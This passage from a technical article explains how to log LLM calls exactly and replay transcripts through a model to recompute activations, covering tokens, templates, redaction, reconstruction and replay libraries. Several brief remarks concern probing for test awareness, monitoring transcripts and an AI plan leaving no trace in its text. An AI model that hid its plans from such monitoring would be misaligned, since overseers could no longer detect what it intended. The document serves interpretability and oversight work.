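| Output token IDs | 151667, 198, 785, … (22 tokens) | Retokenization splits or merges the tokens under study. |
| Log-probability of each output token | −0.01, 0.00, −0.36, … | The researcher cannot compare the replay with the original run. |
| Weights | Qwen3-8B; hash of the weight files | The replay runs a different version of the model. |
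| Adapter | none | The replay omits changes that the adapter made to the model. |
| Tokenizer and chat template | hash of each; thinking on | The researcher matches activations to the wrong words or roles. |
| Precision, software and hardware | bfloat16; vLLM version; GPU type | Rounding differences look like errors in the record, or hide them. |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.6; top-p 0.95; top-k 20 | New samples come from a different distribution than the original. |
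| Active steering | none | The replay omits a vector that changed the answer. |
| Images and other non-text input | none | Placeholders stand in for content that nobody can recover. |

The prompt and output belong in separate lists, even though a replay joins them. vLLM lets an application write the beginning of a reply and have the model continue it. Without a record of where the prompt ended, a researcher might look for the model's decision at a word the application wrote.

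A single version number sometimes isn't enough to identify the weights behind a response, because a trainer may update the model while it is still generating. vLLM can return the weight version for each range of output tokens. Suppose version 41 sampled the first 300 tokens and version 42 sampled the rest. If the server kept the cached keys and values from version 41 after the update, the later activations depend on both sets of weights, so running the whole transcript through either version alone will not reproduce them.

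Researchers need the tokenizer and template to interpret the result of a replay, for example to find the position of the word "calculator" or the end of a tool result, and to build altered versions of the prompt for later experiments. The replay itself doesn't use them if the log already has token IDs. A vLLM request can supply its own template and settings, so these belong in the record of each call rather than in a single note for the whole server.

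Precision can change the weights as well as the rounding. Operators often compress a model to eight or four bits per weight to save memory, so a replay with the original 16-bit weights runs a slightly different network.

Sampling settings can also affect what the log-probabilities mean. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one has a logit that is higher by 1. Its log-probability is −0.31 (a probability of 73%) at a temperature of 1 and −0.13 (88%) at 0.5. The record should state whether the server calculated log-probabilities before or after applying the temperature. Otherwise, a correct replay may appear faulty.

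Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, often by adding a fixed vector at one layer. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents a plug-in for steering models on vLLM servers, and vllm-lens can send a steering vector along with a request. If someone replays the output of a steered model without the vector, the transcript looks right because its tokens are fixed, but the activations are those of the unsteered model. The record should contain the layer, the strength, the positions where the vector applied, and either the vector itself or, if the vector is stored elsewhere, its hash.

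It is best for the application to record a call's parent when it makes the call. NVIDIA warns that the order and timestamps of its records do not show which of several parallel calls led to another. Gym can look for a parent by comparing message histories, but if several earlier calls match equally well, it treats the new call as the start of a separate sequence.

### How quickly logs grow

Agents usually resend the whole history with every call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, call k has 1,000 × k tokens, and 200 calls have

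1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100,000 tokens

Only 200,000 of the task's 20.1 million logged tokens are distinct. At four bytes per token, a log that stores each call in full takes 80.4 MB, while one that stores each token once takes 0.8 MB. For a million such tasks, the totals are about 80 TB and 0.8 TB. Doubling the number of calls per task roughly quadruples the size of the full log and doubles the size of the log that stores each token once.

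Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once and used a stronger compression method. UK AISI reports that together, these changes made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, with larger reductions for longer tasks. The command `inspect log convert` applies both changes to existing logs.

A log with duplicates removed is still exact if the software can restore every call. For token IDs, a simple method is to store the number of tokens at the start of a call that match its parent call, followed by the remaining tokens. This also handles context rewrites. If the harness restarts the context from a new 2,000-token prompt after every 50 calls, the three restarts add only 6,000 tokens to the 200,000.

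The method fails if something near the beginning of the prompt changes with every call. For example, if the system message contains the current time, calls stop matching after the first few dozen tokens and the log grows almost as fast as it would without the method. Matching blocks of tokens anywhere in the prompt solves this.

Storing differences also makes each record depend on earlier ones. To restore call 200, the software may need all 199 calls before it, and one damaged record can make later ones unreadable. Storing a full copy every 50 calls limits the damage and raises the total to about 700,000 tokens, still far below 20.1 million. A hash of each call's complete token sequence lets a researcher confirm that the software restored it correctly.

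Recording fewer tasks also saves space. Gym can record roughly one in N task attempts, record only certain models, or pause recording when the disk is nearly full. NVIDIA suggests these options for training runs and advises full capture for evaluations. These options are poorly suited to investigating rare incidents, since recording one attempt in eight would miss about seven out of eight incidents.

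### Personal data and secrets

An exact record contains everything that users and tools put into the prompt, which can include names, medical details and passwords. Storing token IDs instead of text does not protect this information, because anyone with the tokenizer can turn the IDs back into text.

Redaction protects this information but changes the input. Suppose an email address occupies positions 2,001 to 2,008 of a 10,000-token transcript, and a redaction program replaces it with a single placeholder token. Every later token then moves seven places earlier, and the activations recomputed from position 2,001 onwards are unreliable.

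Redaction programs can miss sensitive text stored as token IDs. A filter that searches for email addresses would find one in the text of a response but not in a list of integers. UK AISI's *Model APIs* describes a filter that removes sensitive or bulky values from Inspect's raw calls before storage, with an example that replaces image data with a short label. Inspect also stores the messages in a separate field of the model event, so filtering the raw call leaves them unchanged. The flag `--no-log-images` removes images from the finished log, though Inspect still sends them to the model, so nobody can replay those calls without another copy of the images.

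It is best to keep passwords and access keys out of the prompt. The harness can give the model a placeholder and insert the real value only when it runs a tool. The exact record then needs no redaction, because the model received only the placeholder. This fails if a tool prints the real value in its output, so the harness should also remove any passwords or keys from tool results before adding them to the prompt.

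Personal data is harder to keep out, since the model often needs it for the task. A developer can keep a redacted transcript for everyday use and an encrypted exact record that only a few investigators can open and that expires after a set time. Encrypting each user's records with a separate key makes deletion easier, because destroying the key makes them all unreadable. The sensitive data still exists until the record expires or its key is destroyed, and a record that expires quickly may be gone before anyone notices an incident.

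If the exact tokens must be removed, the log should record which positions were redacted. For example, replacing an eight-token email address with a made-up one of the same length keeps the later positions aligned. A researcher can then replay the transcript with several different made-up addresses. A finding that holds for all of them probably doesn't depend on the address, though this is weaker evidence than an exact replay. The method works poorly when the removed text is central to the question, such as a medical detail that may have caused a refusal.

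Developers can also compute selected activations or probe scores before they delete the tokens. This has the usual limits of stored activations, and the activations may also reveal something about the deleted text.

Deletion has to cover every place where the tokens are stored. In one of Gym's configurations, a ledger lists the calls in a task attempt, while the training software stores their tokens elsewhere. NVIDIA explains that deleting the ledger leaves those tokens in place. A call that is still running when the ledger is deleted can also save tokens that no ledger refers to, so the training software has to search for them separately. If duplicate tokens are removed, deleting one call may also delete tokens that later calls need for their own records.

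## Reconstructing a prompt from an incomplete log

Many logs contain only a conversation's messages, sometimes with a few numbers about each call. To replay such a call, an analyst has to work out which tokens the messages became. This means listing every prompt that fits the log, building each one, and comparing it with whatever the serving software measured at the time.

### Listing the candidates

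The analyst starts with the saved messages, the tool definitions and the model's chat template, then lists every setting that could have changed the prompt but can't be determined from the log. For Qwen3, these include whether thinking was on, whether the harness sent earlier reasoning back, and which version of the template the server used. Each unknown yes-or-no setting doubles the number of candidate prompts, so five give 2⁵ = 32, which a program can build in seconds.

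If the log still has the model's earlier reasoning, the analyst puts it back wherever the template would have kept it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives the rule for gpt-oss, the company's family of open models. Like Qwen3's rule, it keeps reasoning during a series of tool calls, but it keeps the reasoning since the model's last final answer rather than since the last user message.

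The application's old code can narrow the list. Pydantic's *Messages and chat history* describes how a developer using Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, can replace the model with a function that captures the messages sent to it. Pydantic offers this for testing, but an analyst could also use it to run an old version of an application on a saved history. The provider also matters, because Pydantic AI sends a system message that appears mid-conversation unchanged to providers that accept one there, and as a tagged user message to the others.

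### Matching the token count

Servers commonly report how many tokens a prompt had, and many logs keep this number even when they lose the tokens. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, used it to rebuild agent transcripts from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, for a study of how recognising a test relates to refusing a request. Each saved turn had the request messages, the tool definitions, the reasoning that the model generated and the input token count. The reconstruction had five steps:

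1. Render the messages and tool definitions with the original chat template.
2. Restore reasoning from earlier turns where the template had retained it.
3. Append the reasoning from the current turn.
4. Choose the version whose prompt has exactly the recorded number of tokens.
5. Find the sentences under study in the rebuilt reasoning, then run the whole sequence through the model and read the activations.

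A reconstructed prompt must have the same token count as the original, but a matching count doesn't prove that the prompts are identical. For example, call 2 of the calculator exchange had a 312-token prompt. Suppose its system message also contained the date, but the log did not save it. The counts below are illustrative.

| Candidate for call 2 | Tokens | Fits the recorded 312? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated 2024-09-30, first thinking block kept | 312 | yes |
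| Dated 2024-10-01, first thinking block kept | 312 | yes |
| Dated 2024-09-30, first thinking block removed | 302 | no |
| Dated 2024-09-30, block kept, thinking turned off for the new reply | 316 | no |

The analyst can answer both questions about thinking from the token count, but can't work out the date from it, because Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token and different dates can therefore produce the same count. A timestamp on the call would probably be enough to identify the date, if the analyst knows which time zone the server used.

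Errors can also cancel out: a candidate that drops the ten-token thinking block and uses a tool description ten tokens too long still has 312 tokens. Retokenization can leave the count unchanged too, since H + AVING and HAV + ING are both two tokens. The input count doesn't cover the reply, so if the log saved the reply as text, the analyst should compare its length in tokens with the recorded output count, though this check has the same weaknesses.

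### Stronger checks

Other measurements can separate candidates of equal length. The table lists checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input count of one call | Missing or extra text | Other text of the same length; errors that cancel |
| Input counts of every call in the task | Text that entered or left the context partway through | Other text of the same length |
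| Log-probabilities of the output tokens | Wrong input that affected the reply | Wrong input that hardly affected it |
| Hash of the rendered prompt | Any change in the text | A different split into tokens |
| Hash of the prompt's token IDs | Any change in the prompt's tokens | Wrong weights or a wrong image |

A series of token counts can reveal an event that is missing from the logged messages. If an agent's first three inputs have 8,000, 9,100 and 10,300 tokens and the fourth has 2,400, the harness almost certainly shortened the context before the fourth call.

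Even if the server saved no log-probabilities, the analyst can compute how likely the recorded reply is under each candidate. For candidates A and B and a reply with tokens y(1) to y(n), the comparison is

log P(reply | A) − log P(reply | B) = Σ [ log p( y(t) | A, y(1…t−1) ) − log p( y(t) | B, y(1…t−1) ) ]

where the sum runs over all n tokens. A large positive result favours A. If the reply mentions that September ends today, the candidate with the right date will score far higher. If the reply only gives the product of 17 and 24, the two dates will score almost the same.

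This comparison is risky when the behaviour under investigation is surprising. Suppose an agent deleted a folder and nobody knows its system prompt. A candidate prompt with an instruction to delete old folders makes the deletion much more likely, so it scores best, but that is no evidence that anyone wrote such a prompt. The method can be useful for choosing between a few renderings that the log supports, but it shouldn't be used to invent missing text.

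A matching hash is close to proof, but the analyst can only use it to check candidates they have already built. If none of the 32 candidates matches, the hash doesn't show which part is wrong.

### Gaps that checks cannot fill

Some missing input can be reconstructed from sources that still exist. A known template supplies the markers and the default system message, and version control may hold the tool descriptions from the day of the call. Input that existed only in the prompt can't be recovered this way.

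If an unlogged system prompt is in the application's code, the analyst can look up the right version, but a prompt that someone typed into a settings page and later overwrote is lost. Pydantic AI can reinsert an agent's system prompt when a saved history lacks one, for example because a database did not store it. This helps when continuing a conversation, but the reinserted prompt may differ from the original because the agent's configuration may have changed since the call.

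Summarising a conversation can remove information from the log in two ways. In an example from Pydantic, a cheaper model summarises the oldest ten messages of a long history. The processed history replaces the original unless the developer makes a copy, so the log keeps what later calls received but loses the messages that earlier calls received. Other harnesses keep the whole conversation but discard the summary that later calls received. Running the summariser again would produce a summary with different wording, and perhaps different omissions.

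If part of a prompt is missing from the log, only the activations for tokens before the gap can be recomputed. A long stretch of the prompt may still be usable when the missing part is a summary, but almost nothing is usable when it is the system prompt, because that usually comes at the beginning.

Even an exact record of the input tokens isn't enough to recompute activations if a retired model's weights are gone. Someone may have kept a copy of an open model, but if a company deletes the only copy of a closed one, nobody can replay its calls.

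### What hosted services return and withhold

Customers of closed models face two of these gaps at once: they have no weights, and the services withhold the model's reasoning.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* now states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summaries, and many recent models return no reasoning text by default. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that the session logs Claude Code saved to disk contained a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been.

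The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The application sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to build the prompt. The server ignores any text an application puts into an empty reasoning field. The customer's log therefore contains part of the model's input in a form the customer cannot read.

Even a customer who saved every reasoning block may not know which ones the model received. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, but Claude Haiku 4.5 keeps only the current turn's. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the server drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error, because Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's blocks. The thinking configuration and the effort level also become part of the prompt.

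OpenAI similarly returns its GPT models' reasoning as opaque items, which are encrypted if the customer has chosen not to have responses stored, and reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. The `reasoning.context` setting determines whether the prompt includes reasoning from earlier turns. By default, GPT-5.6 models include that reasoning and earlier models leave it out. Each response includes the mode that applied, which is worth logging.

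Customers can still do a limited form of count matching. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a call that counts the input tokens of a request, and OpenAI lists text, images, files and tools among the inputs its call covers. An analyst could submit a reconstructed history and compare its count with the original. Anthropic bills reasoning blocks as input tokens only if the model received them, so the original count should also show whether earlier reasoning was in the prompt. The comparison checks the messages but doesn't reveal the template or the tokens, and it works only while the service still offers the model.

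Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, could replay such a call. The replay would require the original weights, the template version, the decryption key and the full request. If the provider has not kept the request, the customer's log might supply it, including the encrypted reasoning. Customers who may want an investigation should therefore save the encrypted blocks unchanged, although they look useless.

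OpenAI's open models need not have this problem. Developers who run gpt-oss have access to its raw reasoning, which OpenAI says might help interpretability research.

### Running the text through another model

An outsider with a closed model's transcript can still feed it to an open model and read the open model's activations. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *REVEAL* to make three smaller models better agents without training them. They ran transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the smaller models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-OSS-20B) using teacher forcing.

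For each response in a transcript, the method saves the residual stream at four positions: the end of the previous response, the last prompt token before the new response, and the first and last content tokens of the new response. The first two show how far new feedback, such as a tool result, moved the reader's state:

u(t) = h(last prompt token before response t) − h(end of response t−1)

After the vectors are scaled to a common size, four measures describe each step. U is the length of u(t) divided by the square root of its number of dimensions. S is the cosine of the angle between u(t) and u(t+1), so it is positive when two successive pieces of feedback move the state in similar directions. C is the share of u(t) that remains at the start and end of the response. V measures how highly the words of the response rank in the vocabulary scores that a readout tool computes from the state just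 before the response.

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task four times. For tasks with both successes and failures, the method pairs a step from a successful attempt with a step from a failed one when the two steps have similar U and V. It keeps the half of the pairs that differ most in C and S, and averages the differences between the reader's states in these pairs into one steering vector. While the open model works on a task, the software adds this vector at the last prompt token before every response.

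On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, steering raised the number of tasks solved from 30 to 35 for Qwen, from 18 to 23 for Gemma and from 3 to 9 for GPT-OSS. On 500 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it raised accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points. With a simpler vector, built from successful and failed transcripts without selecting individual steps, the models solved 32, 22 and 6 of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Selecting steps therefore gained only one to three tasks, which could easily be chance. The transcripts also came from the same collection of tasks as the test, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on new tasks.

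These results concern the open models. This kind of replay changes the weights in the formula for activations:

original: h = f(author's weights, author's tokens)

substitute: h′ = f(reader's weights, reader's tokens for the same text)

The second line contains only the author's text. The tokens differ if the models have different tokenizers, and the text is incomplete if the service withheld the reasoning. With fixed weights, the reader's activations depend only on the text it reads, so they cannot contain more information about the author than that text does. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a plan that left no trace in its messages, no open model could recover it by reading them.

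If a probe for signs of being tested gives a high score when Qwen reads a Claude transcript, then Qwen represents the text as test-like. Claude may have done so too, but the score would be just as high if the task looked artificial and Claude had never represented it as test-like.

Du and colleagues found that S followed similar patterns in the three open models, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 on Terminal-Bench after they removed differences between tasks. The models agreed much less on U. All three read the same text, so a pattern they share may come from the text, such as a sudden run of error messages. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same pattern.

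The reader's activations can still be useful for questions that aren't about the author's internal state. A monitor could use them to sort transcripts into harmful and harmless ones, and people could check its accuracy against labelled examples. Reading can make information in a text easier to extract, even though it adds none about the author. A provider could also use unexpected signals in the reader's activations to choose which calls to replay with the real weights.

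In some conversations, the right activations to study are those of the model that read a message rather than the one that wrote it. Pydantic AI lets a developer pass one model's history to another, and in an example from its documentation, GPT-5.2 tells a joke and Gemini 3 Pro explains it. Gemini received GPT-5.2's words as input, so anyone with Gemini's weights could faithfully replay how it processed them. A log should record which model wrote each message, because otherwise an analyst may think Gemini wrote the joke.

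Researchers could use two open models to measure how well a reader model substitutes for an author model. One would write transcripts, and both would then process them. If a probe on the reader predicted the result of a probe on the author better than a text-only classifier did, that would be some evidence for using the substitute with that pair of models and that property. A fine-tuned model and its base model would be a promising first pair because their weights are closely related. If the author model is closed, only its provider could run this test.

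## Running a saved transcript back through the model

In call 2 of the calculator exchange, Qwen3-8B received a 312-token prompt and generated 22 tokens. A researcher with an exact record of that call can recompute the activations that produced those 22 tokens in one pass through the model.

### The procedure

1. Load the recorded weights, in the recorded revision and precision, with any adapter that was active.
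2. Join the token IDs of the prompt and the response into one list, and pass the model this list instead of text.
3. Run one teacher-forced pass over the list.
4. Select the layers and positions that matter for the question.
5. Save each vector with the index and ID of its token, the layer, and the ID of the call.

In simplified Python, with TransformerLens, this looks as follows:

```
record = load_record("calc-7/2")
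model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "Qwen/Qwen3-8B", revision=record.commit, dtype=bfloat16)

ids = record.prompt_ids + record.output_ids     # 312 + 22 = 334
P, T = 312, 22
layer = "blocks.20.hook_resid_post"

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tensor([ids]), names_filter=layer)

rows = range(P - 1, P + T - 1)                  # 311 to 332
save(call="calc-7/2", layer=layer, index=rows,
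     token_read=[ids[i] for i in rows],
     token_predicted=[ids[i + 1] for i in rows],
     vectors=cache[layer][0, rows])
```

The `revision` argument accepts a branch, tag or commit. A commit is safest because a branch can later point to different weights. The code also sets the precision, because the default in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* is 32-bit, whereas most servers run models in 16-bit or less. The filter keeps one layer and drops everything else, including the large attention weights. A researcher who needs only the lower layers can stop the pass early, but then it produces no final probabilities to compare with the log.

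TransformerLens uses replay even for text it has just generated. If a user requests activations from its `generate` function, the function first generates the text, then runs one extra pass over the prompt and the finished response. The result is identical to calling `run_with_cache` on the output.

If each prompt in an agent's task exactly continues the previous prompt and response, a single pass over the last call recomputes the activations for every call, because later tokens cannot change earlier activations. In the earlier example of 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, this means processing 200,000 tokens instead of 20.1 million. Wherever the harness or template rewrote earlier text, the researcher has to start a new pass from the rewritten prompt.

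The format of the saved vectors also matters. *The Geometry of Thought* ran its models in bfloat16, saved the vectors in float16 to limit their size, and converted them to 32-bit numbers for analysis. Float16 takes as much space as bfloat16, but it cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 can. A few models have residual stream values that large, so the saved file is worth checking for infinities.

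### Matching each vector to a token

The pass returns one vector per token at each layer, and the vector at a token's own position is not the one that predicted it. *The Geometry of Thought* has a clear way of numbering them. Let P be the number of prompt tokens, T the number of response tokens, and H the saved vectors of one layer, counted from zero. The series begins at the last prompt token:

h(0) = H[P − 1]

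h(t) = H[P − 1 + t], for t = 1 to T

Here h(t) is the state at response token t, after the model has read that token. The state that predicted token t is one place earlier:

h(t − 1) = H[P + t − 2]

Suppose the prompt is "The opposite of hot is", which a tokenizer splits into five tokens, and the model responds with "cold", a full stop and an end marker. Then P = 5 and T = 3.

| Vector | Token at this position | Name in the series | Response token it predicted |
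|---|---|---|---|
| H[0] | The | – | – |
| H[1] | opposite | – | – |
| H[2] | of | – | – |
| H[3] | hot | – | – |
| H[4] | is | h(0) | cold |
| H[5] | cold | h(1) | full stop |
| H[6] | full stop | h(2) | end marker |
| H[7] | end marker | h(3) | – |

H[4] to H[6] produced the response, while H[7] probably exists only in the replay.

An error of one position can reverse a finding. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model had selected "cold" before writing it. At H[4] the word is not yet part of the input, so a probe that detects it there has found something the model computed. At H[5] the input includes the word, so almost any probe for "cold" will succeed. Likewise, evidence that an agent decided to delete a folder should come from positions before the command, since the input at later positions includes the command itself.

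H[5] is still the right vector for some questions, such as how the model represents its answer after giving it. Saving both the token the model read and the token it predicted, as in the code above, lets a later analyst tell which vector they have.

The easiest way to find the right token in a long response is to search the list of token IDs. *The Geometry of Thought* used prompts that requested a fixed phrase before the answer, such as "Final:" in mathematics problems. It then located the tokens of that phrase and took the next non-whitespace token as the start of the answer. If that token is at index i, the state that predicted it is at i − 1, which may be the position of a space or line break.

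### Errors that produce no warning

A replay can finish and return vectors of the right width even if something in the input or the model was wrong. The most common errors of this kind add or move tokens.

Text input can easily end up with two start-of-text tokens. The chat templates of Llama models write this token into the rendered prompt, and a tokenizer that receives the prompt as text may add another in front. In the example above, the extra token moves "is" from index 4 to index 5, so H[4] becomes the state at "hot". TransformerLens' reference attributes most off-by-one position errors to the setting that controls whether this token is added. It also notes that attention heads tend to attend to position 0 by default, so a change there may affect activations throughout the sequence.

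Text input can also lose a token at the end. Some models, such as OLMo, have tokenizers that append an end-of-text token. For these models, TransformerLens strips trailing end-of-text tokens, so a transcript that originally ended with one loses it. Using token IDs avoids both problems.

When a researcher processes several transcripts together, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make all the sequences the same length. Padding the eight-token example to twelve tokens on the left moves "The" to index 4 and "is" to index 8. The model also needs position numbers that start at the first real token and a mask that hides the padding. Padding on the right is simpler for a replay because the real tokens keep their indices and causal attention already prevents them from attending to later tokens. Libraries often pad on the left by default because generation requires it, so the researcher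 may have to change the setting.

Chat templates can change the replayed prompt when a tool expects messages. The examples for vLLM-Lens, a plug-in that returns activations from a vLLM server, pass a message history to the model, and the server applies the template. If a researcher pastes an already rendered prompt into a user message, the server wraps it in a second set of markers. The model then processes the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies, as text quoted by a user. The examples also turn thinking off, so copying that setting for a transcript written with thinking on will produce a different prompt.

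A missing adapter is harder to notice because the tokens are all correct. A server can hold one base model and several LoRA adapters, and vLLM-Lens selects an adapter for each request by name, number and file path. If the replay omits the adapter, the base model processes the transcript without an error. Suppose a company trained a LoRA adapter to handle refunds and the resulting model began approving fraudulent ones. A replay without the adapter would show only the base model's activations, and the researcher might conclude that nothing in the activations explains the behaviour. In TransformerLens, the researcher can merge the adapter into a Hugging Face model and pass the merged model to the library.

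Software updates can introduce errors too. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. They used to return a tuple whose first item was the activations for the entire batch, and now they return the activations directly. Code that still asks for the first item gets only the first transcript in the batch, and the next line may then select a token where it used to select a transcript. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The notes on a replay should therefore include the version of the analysis software, just as the log should include the server version.

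Two quick checks catch most of these errors. The researcher can compare the number of tokens the model received with the number in the log, and compute the log-probability of each recorded response token from the vectors that should have predicted it. If the index is off by one, the template was applied twice, or an adapter that influenced the response is missing, the recorded tokens usually have much lower log-probabilities than in the original run. Small differences are harder to interpret. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* warns against blaming them on rounding without a measurement, because a real bug can look the same. It recommends repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers, which shrinks rounding errors but doesn't remove differences caused by bugs.

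### How TransformerLens changes a model's weights

HookedTransformer, the older way of loading a model in TransformerLens, changes the model's weights before the first forward pass. Its predictions should still match the original model's, but many of its activations differ. Anyone who compares these activations with another tool's, or applies a probe trained elsewhere to them, needs to know which ones differ.

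The changes exploit a step called layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which many models apply each time an attention module or MLP reads from the residual stream. For a residual vector x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = w · (x − m) / s + b

where m is the mean of the numbers in x, s is the root mean square of x − m, and w and b are vectors learned in training. Multiplication by w is element by element. The result then goes through a weight matrix W with a bias c.

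Folding moves w and b into that matrix. HookedTransformer multiplies each row of W by the matching element of w, and adds bW to c. The module's output stays the same, and the LayerNorm only has to subtract the mean and divide. A set of technical notes for the library, *further comments*, explains that the division cannot be folded because it is not linear. Doubling x leaves the result unchanged.

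HookedTransformer centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that everything they write has a mean of zero. This doesn't affect later modules, because every LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. For example, centring turns the vector (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0). Both become (1.22, −1.22, 0) after LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by s.

A probe can distinguish them, because it reads the residual stream without a LayerNorm. Suppose the probe multiplies x by a vector p and adds up the results. On the centred vector its score becomes

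p · x − m × (sum of the elements of p)

The mean m is different at every token, so moving the probe's threshold by a fixed amount doesn't correct for this.

HookedTransformer also changes the final scores, or logits. It centres the matrix that computes them from the last residual vector, which subtracts the same amount from every logit at a position. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, but the probabilities stay at 67%, 24% and 9% because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore warns that the logits will not match Hugging Face's. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* explains that the log-probabilities do not change, so a replay should compare those instead.

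The library also moves a constant term out of each attention head. Attention weights add up to 1, so the bias in a head's values contributes the same amount at every position. HookedTransformer combines these amounts into one bias for the whole layer, which changes the values and outputs of individual heads but not the layer's output.

Much of this, including the centring problem, applies mainly to older models such as GPT-2. Recent models such as Llama, Qwen3 and Phi-4 use RMSNorm, which divides by the size of the vector without subtracting the mean, so removing the mean of the residual stream would change their predictions. According to TransformerLens, users should turn off centring and the folding of biases for these models. Folding w is still valid. In a model like Qwen3-8B, the residual stream should therefore keep its original values, and the differences appear just after each normalisation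 step, in the attention heads and in the logits.

### TransformerBridge in version 3

Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, from April 2026, replaced HookedTransformer with TransformerBridge as the recommended way to load a model. HookedTransformer fitted every supported architecture into its own implementation of the transformer. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes any divergence from the Hugging Face version as a potential source of bugs. TransformerBridge instead runs Hugging Face's code and attaches hook points to it using adapter code for each architecture. It leaves the weights unchanged, and a test suite compares its outputs with Hugging Face's.

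Researchers who want the old behaviour can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model. By default, this overwrites the weights in memory, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. Calling the function twice repeats the centring. With `no_processing=True`, the function restores the old hook names without changing the weights.

Compatibility mode is still useful for some analyses. The logit lens, for example, converts the residual stream at a middle layer into vocabulary scores as if that layer were the last. TransformerLens recommends processed weights for this because the raw ones give wrong attributions. It also recommends them for comparing the lengths of residual vectors, because centring gives the residual stream a meaningful zero. In *further comments*, the author is less sure about centring, which removes one direction from the residual stream, and has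 "no idea" why that would be useful.

Raw weights are the better choice for most replays because the resulting activations can be compared directly with those from other tools that run the original model. Processing the weights also introduces small numerical changes, which can send a token to a different expert in a mixture-of-experts model. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises users of such models to skip weight processing or raise the precision. However, if a probe was trained on activations from processed weights, the replay has to use the same processing.

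HookedTransformer works throughout version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. Anyone who plans to repeat an older analysis should record the library version and processing options with the results.

### Other tools for replay

nnsight is another library that runs Hugging Face's code. A researcher can use it to read or change values anywhere in a model, but has to know what each architecture calls its parts. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. nnterp, which Dumas built on top of nnsight, gives them the same name in more than 50 model variants. It also tests each model when it loads, checking for instance that attention weights add up to 1 and that changing an activation changes the output. Dumas reports that these tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day, though he describes them as sanity checks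 that can miss subtle bugs.

Tools built on vLLM suit larger models and larger sets of transcripts. vLLM-Lens can split a model across several GPUs and machines. It returns the residual stream at the layers specified in the request, but capturing other activations requires editing its source code.

vLLM itself can now save the residual stream at selected layers. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the makers of a competing tool, describes the feature as limited to prompt tokens and presents this as a weakness. For replay it hardly matters. A researcher can submit the recorded prompt and response together as one long prompt, ask for a single new token, and discard it. The feature even saves the token IDs next to the vectors, which makes it easy to confirm that the right tokens went in. DMI's own tool also captures queries, keys, values and MLP activations, about 13 times as much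 data per token by its makers' count for Qwen3-4B.

Few of these tools can read attention weights directly, because fast attention software computes them in small blocks and never stores the full set. nnterp switches to a slower method when a user requests the weights. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) saves the queries and keys of chosen heads and recomputes the weights from those. The plug-in also captures the residual stream and can steer the model.

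The most extensive of the vLLM tools is interp-engine, from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, lists 34 hook points with the same names in every architecture, and says the team has compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other tools. The comparisons also revealed errors in some of those tools.

| Tool | Runs on | What it exposes | Model sizes and coverage |
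|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerBridge | Hugging Face | Hook points throughout the model, including attention weights | Over 9,000 models; can split one across several GPUs |
| nnsight | Hugging Face | Any component, under the model's own names | Any Hugging Face architecture; can run on remote machines |
| nnterp | Hugging Face, through nnsight | Inputs and outputs of layers, attention and MLPs; attention weights for most models | Over 50 model variants |
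| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream; steering | Models that need several GPUs or machines |
| vLLM's own extraction | vLLM | Residual stream at selected layers, for prompt tokens | DMI's comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model |
| vLLM Hook v1 | vLLM | Residual stream, queries and keys; steering | The sample configuration is for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| interp-engine | vLLM by default | 34 hook points, for reading and changing | Over 50 models checked, from GPT-2 upwards |

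The published speed figures come from the tools' makers. Lin claims more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about one-seventh the running time in one demonstration with the same model. Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown during generation. Dumas cites nnsight's developers, who found nnsight at least as fast as TransformerLens.

Replay speed matters little when investigating a single incident. Even at 100 tokens per second, which is slow for a replay, a 10,000-token transcript takes under two minutes. It matters more that the tool accepts token IDs and exposes the activations the investigator needs. Using the software that originally served the model may also bring the recomputed activations closer to the originals. Speed becomes important when someone replays millions of transcripts to train a probe or search for rare events.

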